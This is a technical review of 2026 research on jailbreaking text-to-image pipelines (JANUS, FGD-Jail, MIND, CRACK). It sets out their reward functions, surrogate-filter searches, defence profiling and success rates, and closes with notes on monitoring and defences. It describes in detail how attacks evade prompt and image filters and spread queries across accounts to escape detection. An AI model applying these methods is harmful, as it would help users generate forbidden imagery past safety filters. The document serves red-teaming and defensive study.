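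Low false-positive rates make this much easier. At the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's newest system, an account that sends 1,000 ordinary queries would receive 0.5 flags on average. If flags on harmless queries were independent, its chance of receiving ten or more would be about one in six billion, while an attacker who sent as many queries and had half of them flagged would receive 500. In practice the flags aren't independent, because a biologist who asks about pathogens all day will receive far more than the average user. A provider therefore needs to consider what the flagged requests have in common as well as how many there are.

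An attacker can spread the queries over many accounts, as Debenedetti and colleagues note. If each of 16,500 accounts stops just short of its limit, counting flags per account detects nothing. The provider then has to link accounts by payment details, network addresses or similar requests. Some monitoring of individual accounts already exists, and UK AISI says repeated flags on a standard OpenAI account would probably lead to a ban.

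Monitoring is least effective against transfer attacks because they send few queries. McKenzie and colleagues therefore advise providers not to give attackers a good surrogate by releasing an open model closely related to the classifier or offering the classifier as a separate moderation service. They also recommend building classifiers from private models or training them on private data. The probe in Anthropic's newer system already has some of this protection because it depends on the internal state of a model whose weights are secret.

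Keeping a defence's design secret provides limited protection. Nasr and colleagues attacked a system that relied on a hidden second run of the model. Their search succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of how the system worked, and 95% of the time with the full design. They advise companies to tell their human testers how the defences work, because testing without that knowledge will overstate the protection against an attacker who learns the design.

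## 2026: whole-pipeline rewards and zero-query attacks on image generators

Transfer attacks give a provider little to monitor, but against guarded chat models they had succeeded less often than attacks that used the target's replies. Two papers from 2026 suggest opposite answers on whether this also holds for image generators. Zheng and colleagues, who published JANUS in March, attribute the weakness of earlier attacks to proxy losses and instead optimise the result of the whole pipeline. In August, Li and colleagues presented FGD-Jail, which sends nothing to the target while building a prompt, and reported a higher average success rate than five other attacks, including SneakyPrompt.

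### One weight, learned from the pipeline

JANUS works with two probability distributions over prompts. N_t produces prompts close to the forbidden request, and N_c produces prompts close to a cleaned copy of it, without the explicit words. The attack mixes them:

p_α(x) = α · N_t(x) + (1 − α) · N_c(x).

To draw a prompt, the attacker uses N_t with probability α and N_c otherwise. The weight α is the only number that the attack learns from the target. Each prompt x that returns a picture y earns the reward

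R(x) = passed(x, y) · S(y) − log p_α(x),

where S scores how harmful the picture is. The log term favours improbable prompts, which keeps the search varied. The attacker updates α with the same policy-gradient estimator as in SneakyPrompt, which here needs the derivative

d/dα log p_α(x) = [N_t(x) − N_c(x)] / p_α(x).

If the two distributions almost never produce the same prompt, this is 1/α for a prompt from N_t and −1/(1 − α) for one from N_c. At α = 0.5 the values are 2 and −2, as in the earlier example with cat prompts A and B. The same noise does much less damage to JANUS because it has only one number to learn, whereas SneakyPrompt had to learn about tens of thousands of words from a few dozen replies.

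JANUS still relies on a proxy. It builds N_t and N_c by minimising the embedding-similarity loss, 1 − cos, before it sends anything to the target. That loss determines which prompts the attack can try, and the pipeline's reward only sets how often it draws from each distribution. Zheng and colleagues prove that the mixture's average similarity to the request is at least that of the worse distribution, but this guarantee is weak because the cleaned copy of "a cat asleep on a piano" could describe a piano with no cat.

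The published objective also gives the reward little influence over α. Let r_t and r_c be the average values of passed · S for prompts from the two distributions. The average for the mixture is α · r_t + (1 − α) · r_c, a straight line, so the pipeline's result alone would always favour α = 0 or α = 1. Only the log term favours a mixture. If the distributions are equally varied and don't overlap, the best weight is

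α* = 1 / (1 + exp(r_c − r_t)).

Both averages lie between 0 and 1, so α* always stays between 0.27 and 0.73. Suppose prompts near the cat request average 0.02 and prompts near the cleaned copy average 0.10. The second average is five times the first, but α* is 0.48, so the attacker still draws almost half of the prompts from near the cat request. The researchers may have given the log term a smaller weight in practice, which would push α toward 0 or 1.

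In their tests, a trained α beat every fixed value they tried. For any one request, the success rate at a fixed α is a weighted average of the rates at α's two extremes. A trained α can therefore do better by settling at different values for different requests, or because the attack keeps the best prompts it happens to draw during training, which would be selection rather than learning. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

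### JANUS on open models and services

Zheng and colleagues took 200 requests from a public collection of user-written prompts and built ten attack prompts for each. On the two open models, a text classifier checked the prompt and Stable Diffusion's own filter checked the picture. The table gives ASR-8.

| System | JANUS | Best other attack |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 58.20% | 24.26% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 43.15% | 25.30% |
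| DALL·E 3 | 3.39% | 2.13% |
| Midjourney | 2.59% | 2.07% |

JANUS leads on every system, by 18 or more percentage points on the open models but by only about one point or less on the commercial services. The paper's text reports a 6.20% success rate for JANUS on Midjourney, but that rate covers only prompts that had already passed the text filter.

The success rate omits one of the paper's three conditions for a successful attack, that the picture resemble the request. A picture counts if it passes the image filter and a detector classifies it as sexual or otherwise unsafe. The researchers report similarity separately, as an average, and JANUS has the highest score on all four systems. They don't name the scorer S used in the reward, so it could be the same detector that judged the final results.

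### Multiplying the columns

The paper defines ASR as the share of prompts that pass the text filter multiplied by the share of those that then succeed. Both shares appear beside the ASR. In the table, "Zhuang" is an adaptation of the query-free attack by Zhuang and colleagues, and in PGJ a language model rewrites the request without feedback from the target.

| System and attack | Passed text filter | Succeeded after passing | Product | Reported ASR-8 |
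|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5, JANUS | 94.25% | 46.65% | 44.0% | 43.15% |
| SD 3.5, Zhuang | 37.00% | 28.65% | 10.6% | 25.30% |
| SD 3.5, PGJ | 32.75% | 41.21% | 13.5% | 17.15% |
| SD 3.5, SneakyPrompt | 34.00% | 31.00% | 10.5% | 11.24% |
| DALL·E 3, JANUS | 12.98% | 12.62% | 1.6% | 3.39% |
| DALL·E 3, Zhuang | 6.40% | 2.07% | 0.1% | 1.53% |
| DALL·E 3, PGJ | 7.05% | 7.27% | 0.5% | 2.13% |
| DALL·E 3, SneakyPrompt | 8.21% | 7.35% | 0.6% | 0.72% |

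The reported 25.30% for the best baseline on Stable Diffusion 3.5 is more than twice its product. The products put JANUS ahead by a factor of about three on both systems, a larger relative lead than the reported rates give, so the errors don't favor it. But the products also lower its success rate on DALL·E 3 to 1.6%, and the paper's own ablation gives 1.39% for the same attack on the same service. The columns for Midjourney agree much better with the reported rates.

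The discrepancies also affect how SneakyPrompt compares with Zhuang and PGJ, neither of which uses the target's responses. SneakyPrompt uses feedback from a pipeline but optimises a proxy, the similarity between picture and request. By the reported rates, it trails both attacks. By the products, it roughly ties with Zhuang on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and slightly beats both on DALL·E 3. Neither set of numbers shows a clear benefit from querying a pipeline when the search optimises only that proxy.

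Most of JANUS's lead on the open models comes from getting more prompts past the text filter. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, JANUS gets 2.9 times as many prompts past it as PGJ does, but the prompts that pass are only 1.1 times as likely to succeed. The pattern on SDXL is similar. An attack that optimises the outcome of the whole pipeline should also be better at producing forbidden pictures that the image filter misses, but that part of the gain is small.

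JANUS's text-filter rate is also exactly 94.25% on both open models. Attacks that never query the target should have identical rates, since the two pipelines share a text filter, but JANUS supposedly learned from each pipeline separately, so the match is surprising. Perhaps prompts from one model were reused on the other, in which case one of the two results measures transfer.

The ablation on Stable Diffusion 3.5 compares JANUS with two reduced versions.

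| Version | Passed text filter | Succeeded after passing | ASR-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 94.25% | 46.65% | 44.50% |
| Fixed reward in place of the harmfulness score | 91.50% | 35.15% | 32.33% |
| One distribution instead of two | 97.00% | 28.00% | 26.87% |

Holding the reward fixed lowers the score by 12 points and dropping one distribution lowers it by 18, so the choice of search space mattered at least as much as the reward. The version with a fixed reward apparently still received feedback on whether each prompt had passed, and it beat the best baseline's reported 25.30%. Neither change removes all of the target's feedback, so the ablation can't measure how much the queries contribute.

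The paper also doesn't report how many queries JANUS sent. It reports a mean of 88 seconds per successful prompt, compared with 82 for SneakyPrompt and 54 for PGJ. If each image took at least a second to generate, that would allow at most 88 queries, but a provider who limits or monitors queries needs the actual count.

### Searching against two surrogate filters

FGD-Jail starts from the observation that the prompt filter and the generator process the same text for different purposes. Li and colleagues call this the filter-generator discrepancy. Let A_F(x, c) be how well the filter recognises a concept c in prompt x, and A_G(x, c) how well the generator does. The attacker wants an altered prompt x′ with

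A_F(x′, c) much smaller than A_F(x, c), and A_G(x′, c) ≈ A_G(x, c).

The attacker can't observe either quantity, so the attack estimates both with public models. It first scores every possible edit as Q = g · P. The gate g is 1 if the edit makes a surrogate filter less likely to recognise the concept and 0 otherwise, and P is how much of the meaning the edit preserves, measured with a public CLIP encoder. Only edits with Q above zero enter the search.

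A genetic algorithm then combines the remaining edits. It uses two surrogate filters, an ordinary text classifier and a language model trained to judge safety, and takes the worse of their two risk scores:

R(x′) = max(R_classifier, R_language model).

The quantity it maximises is

S − λR − Ω, if R is above a threshold τ

S − Ω, if R is at or below τ,

where S is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and altered prompts, λ weights the risk, and Ω penalises lost concepts and awkward changes in length or word order. Below the threshold, lowering the risk further earns nothing, so the search concentrates on preserving meaning. In a small pilot test, a stricter threshold had produced prompts that passed but no longer drew what the request described.

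The four cat prompts show how this works, with invented risk scores, λ = 1, τ = 0.3 and no penalties.

| Prompt | Similarity S | Classifier's risk | Language model's risk | Quantity maximised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

The search picks B, the best prompt, whereas similarity multiplied by the chance of passing picked C. But the result depends on the surrogates. If the language model gave B a risk of 0.60, B would score 0.20 and drop below both C and D. The formula also leaves out the generated picture and any image filter, so FGD-Jail belongs in the top left cell of the grid, which covers proxies computed on surrogates.

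### FGD-Jail on six pipelines

Li and colleagues built six pipelines by combining two text filters with three open generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and SDXL. The filters were a small classifier based on DistilBERT and ShieldGemma, a language model from Google. They used 150 requests, 120 of them sexual, and two automatic judges, MHSC and Q16. The comparison included two further attacks that never query the target, DACA and U3-Attack. The results are averaged over the six pipelines.

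| Attack | Bypass rate | ASR-4, MHSC | ASR-4, Q16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGD-Jail | 62.3% | 29.2% | 33.3% |
| PGJ | 49.0% | 21.2% | 21.3% |
| DACA | 46.7% | 10.8% | 13.7% |
| SneakyPrompt | 33.0% | 10.9% | 12.9% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 17.3% | 10.6% | 11.3% |
| U3-Attack | 14.0% | 11.2% | 12.7% |

FGD-Jail beat the second-best attack by 8 points under one judge and 12 under the other. DACA also had a high bypass rate but little success. It got 59.3% of its prompts past ShieldGemma, more than FGD-Jail's 49.3%, but succeeded less often on all three generators.

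SneakyPrompt was also a transfer attack in this comparison, so the win over it doesn't show that a zero-query attack can beat a query attack. The researchers ran SneakyPrompt's search on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with that model's own safety checker, then sent the finished prompts to the six pipelines. The safety checker was a poor surrogate for the two text filters, which gave the search no feedback and later blocked two thirds of its prompts. Li and colleagues argue that SneakyPrompt had an advantage on the two pipelines with Stable Diffusion 1.5, but that advantage applied only to the generator.

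MMA-Diffusion's results are further evidence of how much an exact copy of the text encoder helps an attack. MMA-Diffusion searches for prompts using Stable Diffusion 1.5's text encoder, and 32.0% of its prompts passed ShieldGemma. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 behind the filter, its ASR-4 under MHSC was 30.7%, so nearly every prompt that passed also worked. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 behind the same filter, ASR-4 was 12.7%.

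A separate test shows what each of FGD-Jail's surrogate filters contributed.

| Surrogates in the search | Bypass, DistilBERT filter | Bypass, ShieldGemma | Mean ASR-4, MHSC | Mean ASR-4, Q16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 80.0% | 10.7% | 25.2% | 28.6% |
| Language model only | 66.0% | 43.3% | 29.7% | 32.2% |
| Both | 75.3% | 49.3% | 29.2% | 33.3% |

Prompts built against the classifier alone nearly always failed on ShieldGemma. Prompts built against the language model alone still passed the DistilBERT filter 66% of the time, although the paper describes the two failures as mirror images. On average, the language model alone did about as well as both surrogates together. The main advantage of using both is that the attacker doesn't have to guess which kind of filter a service uses. However, both surrogates came from the same broad families as the filters under attack, and a real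 service may use a different kind.

Screening the edits beforehand helped less than the paper's emphasis on the discrepancy suggests. Without screening, the average ASR-4 fell to 25.7% and 28.8%, still above PGJ's rates. Some individual results also look odd. On one pipeline, U3-Attack's success rate under Q16 was 13.3% with one picture per request and 12.0% with four. The rate can't drop if the four pictures include the first, so the researchers presumably generated them separately. On SDXL with the DistilBERT filter, FGD-Jail scored 18.67% under MHSC with either one or four pictures. The reduced versions of the attack all gained substantially from the extra pictures, and three of them overtook the full version.

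### Forty-five prompts on GPT-image-2

The study's only test on a commercial service used OpenAI's GPT-image-2. The table shows the reported percentages as counts out of 45, the apparent sample size.

| Attack | Passed | MHSC, first picture | MHSC, any of four | Q16, first picture | Q16, any of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGD-Jail | 42 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 18 |
| PGJ | 35 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 10 |
| U3-Attack | 37 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
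| MMA-Diffusion | 45 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 15 |
| SneakyPrompt | 37 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| DACA | 42 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

With four pictures, FGD-Jail leads by 26.67% to 20.00% under MHSC, or 12 prompts to 9, and by 18 prompts to 16 under Q16. Differences that small could easily be due to chance. Its lead on the first picture, 10 to 4 and 10 to 6, is better evidence that its prompts work more reliably, though the counts are still low.

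The results depend as much on the judge as on the attack. SneakyPrompt succeeded on 5 prompts according to MHSC and 15 according to Q16, and the second-place attack differs between the two judges. If a judge wrongly flags 10% of harmless pictures, about a third of all sets of four harmless pictures would contain at least one false "success", so some of the Q16 counts may include many false positives. The paper doesn't report error rates for either judge on this service.

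### What may reconcile the two results

JANUS and FGD-Jail have not been compared on the same pipeline, and the most important difference between their tests is the image filter. None of FGD-Jail's six pipelines had one, so a prompt always succeeded if it passed the text filter and produced the forbidden content. Text similarity and two surrogate filters are reasonable proxies for that outcome. They are less reliable when the pipeline has an image filter, because the filter is most likely to block the images that best match a forbidden request.

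To measure how much additional filters matter, Wen and colleagues had a language model write 10,000 random paraphrases of forbidden requests and counted how many passed every filter and still produced a picture that matched the request. With only a text filter, 12.3% did. Adding an image filter cut this to 2.7%, and adding a filter that compares text and picture cut it to 0.4%. A pipeline with only a text filter is therefore much easier to attack and lacks most of the difficulty that a whole-pipeline reward is meant to handle.

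The studies also gave their baselines different resources. Both used a DistilBERT text filter, apparently the same one, but PGJ passed it 32.75% of the time in the JANUS study and 60.67% in the other. Zheng and colleagues ran PGJ with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, while Li and colleagues used GPT-5.4. The requests also differed, but the stronger writing model probably explains much of the gap. If PGJ had passed the filter 60.67% of the time in the JANUS study, and images from the prompts that passed had succeeded at the same rate as before, its ASR-8 would have been about 25% instead of the 13.5% implied by the columns.

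The requests, the judge and the number of attempts can change a result more than the choice of attack does. In the JANUS study, SneakyPrompt's ASR-8 on DALL·E 3 was 0.72% and PGJ's was 2.13%. When Wen and colleagues ran both attacks on the same service, SneakyPrompt succeeded 21% to 26% of the time and PGJ 20% to 26%. These gaps are far larger than JANUS's lead of about one point on DALL·E 3, so comparing its 3.39% there with FGD-Jail's 26.67% on GPT-image-2 shows almost nothing about which attack is stronger.

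Neither paper includes a direct test, which would keep the search method, the requests and the judge the same and change only the source of the reward. For example, researchers could run JANUS once with replies from the target and once with replies from a public copy of the pipeline, then score both sets of prompts on the target.

### Building a profile of the defence

A third approach is to query the target and use its replies to build a model of its defences. Papernot and colleagues had done this for image classifiers in 2016, by training a substitute network on the target's labels. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models*, describe a much smaller model for image generators, as part of an attack called MIND. (The lead author, Dongdong Yang, led none of the earlier studies by Yang and colleagues.)

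MIND keeps a profile of the target with four parts: how far it relies on text or image filtering, how strict it is, how easily rewritten prompts lose their meaning, and how likely each concept is to cause a block. After a refusal or a harmless picture, a language model guesses which concept was responsible, and the attack updates that concept's score:

G(c) ← G(c) + η · [1 − G(c)] · p(cause | c),

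where η is a learning rate and p is the language model's confidence in its guess. Suppose "cat" has a score of 0.2, η is 0.3 and the confidence is 0.8. One refusal raises the score to 0.2 + 0.3 · 0.8 · 0.8 ≈ 0.39, and a second raises it to 0.54.

Yang and colleagues call this an approximate Bayesian update, but the published rule can only raise a score, whereas a Bayesian estimate would also fall when a prompt about cats got through. The profile depends on guesses about causes, and because scores never fall, a wrong guess stays in it.

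The profile doesn't replace the target as a source of rewards, as a surrogate filter does in FGD-Jail. Its purpose is to help a language model write the next prompts, all of which still go to the target. The reward distinguishes five kinds of reply:

- a refusal in words earns nothing
- a blocked picture earns a small constant
- a harmless picture earns a fraction of its similarity S to the request
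- a forbidden but off-target picture earns more, depending on how forbidden and how far off it is
- a forbidden picture that matches the request earns 1 + P · S, where P is the judge's probability that it is forbidden.

This avoids the fault that made SneakyPrompt's reward favour prompt D in the cat example. The example again assumes that a cat picture has a similarity of 0.27, that any other picture has 0.20, and that every prompt that passes the filter returns a picture. It now also assumes that P is 0.9 for a cat and that the reward for a harmless picture is half its similarity.

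| Prompt | Average similarity reward | Average reward in MIND | Chance of a cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.005 | 0.016 | 1.2% |
| B | 0.114 | 0.279 | 20% |
| C | 0.186 | 0.193 | 9.0% |
| D | 0.199 | 0.110 | 1.0% |

The large bonus for success ranks B first, while the partial credit still helps guide the search before it finds a cat.

The researchers tested MIND on 95 sexual requests, with six filters placed one at a time around Stable Diffusion 1.5. With the better of two writing models, MIND succeeded on an average of 95.6% of requests, compared with 76.8% for MMA-Diffusion, which had access to the target's own text encoder, and 28.1% for SneakyPrompt. Combined defences blocked far more attacks. With two filters around a version of the model that steers away from forbidden concepts, MIND's best rate was 24.2%, while no other attack exceeded 7.4%.

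On three commercial models, the better writing model gave the following results. The stricter criterion requires the picture to match the request as well.

| Model | Best other attack | MIND | MIND, stricter criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.5 (Alibaba) | 30.5% | 91.6% | 81.1% |
| Seedream 5.0 (ByteDance) | 32.6% | 86.3% | 72.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 22.1% | 70.5% | 57.9% |

The paper gives no stricter figures for the other attacks, so the size of MIND's lead on that measure is unknown.

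These rates allow up to about 50 queries per request, because the search keeps five prompts and runs for ten rounds. The detector that guides the search is also one of the measures of success, so its errors can accumulate over repeated attempts, as they could in the DiffZOO tests. Checks by Yang and colleagues limit this concern. Two people reviewed 100 samples and largely agreed with the automatic verdicts. For four of the filters, a second detector gave rates of 84% to 86%, compared with 80% to 100% from the first. But raising the first detector's threshold lowered MIND's rate on SDXL from 97.9% to 78.9%, so the highest figures depend partly on a lenient threshold.

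An ablation on SDXL measures the value of the profile more directly.

| Version of MIND | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 97.9% | 14.3 |
| Without the defence profile | 83.2% | 25.0 |
| With only pass-or-fail signals | 84.2% | 23.4 |
| Without memory of earlier successes | 91.6% | 15.4 |

The profile and the detailed feedback each save about ten queries per request. This is rare evidence of how many queries an attack that models its target needs, but the paper lists no added filter on SDXL, so it's unclear what defence there was to profile.

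MIND also needs replies that reveal where a request failed. In another test, it identified the type of defence after one round in 82% to 98% of cases. This is fairly easy, because a text filter returns a refusal, an image filter returns a blank or blurred picture, and an altered generator returns a harmless picture. Making all refusals look alike, as McKenzie and colleagues advise, would hide the difference between text and image filters. An attacker could still recognise an altered generator, because it has to return a picture.

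### A surrogate that the attacker builds by hand

Wen and colleagues assume less informative replies in their attack, CRACK. The attacker learns only whether the target blocked a request, and sees the picture if it didn't. To find out why a prompt might fail, the attacker uses a private stand-in for the defences that combines a list of words and patterns, a language model that scores risk, and a CLIP check of text against picture.

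The researchers designed this stand-in themselves, and the target's replies never change it. They assume that a prompt which looks harmless to all three parts will probably pass any real system that checks similar things. What CRACK learns, by reinforcement learning, is which of five rewriting strategies to use after each kind of failure. Its reward adds a bonus for passing every layer to the score

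s = a · (language model's score) + b · (reduction in CLIP similarity to an unsafe concept).

The second term rewards the attacker for moving away from forbidden content, as prompt D does. Only the language model's score depends on whether the prompt keeps the original request, and that model doesn't receive the image. So much of the reward is a proxy, even though the attack queries a pipeline.

On DALL·E 3, CRACK succeeded on 39% to 49% of requests, depending on the test set and the judge, while the best of six other attacks reached 25% to 26%. Its highest rate, 99.63% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, comes from resubmitting prompts that had already worked once. Some of the paper's results are inconsistent. For example, the result for one filter is 66.35% in the text but 76.35% in the table.

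The claim that CRACK needs only six queries is also doubtful. Wen and colleagues count three rounds, each with one evaluation by the stand-in and one score from the judge. These are calls to the attacker's own models, but the paper compares them with SneakyPrompt's 40 queries to an image generator. CRACK could have sent more or fewer than six requests to the target.

Wen and colleagues also took pairs of prompts that worked, found the midpoint between their CLIP embeddings, and tested the nearest real prompt. Only 16% to 24% of these midpoints worked, so two successful prompts often have failures between them. Wen and colleagues take this as a reason to switch strategies rather than follow one direction. But under the full set of filters, 23.5% of midpoints worked, compared with 0.4% of random paraphrases on the same set of requests. This gives an attacker who has found two working prompts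 good reason to keep searching near them.
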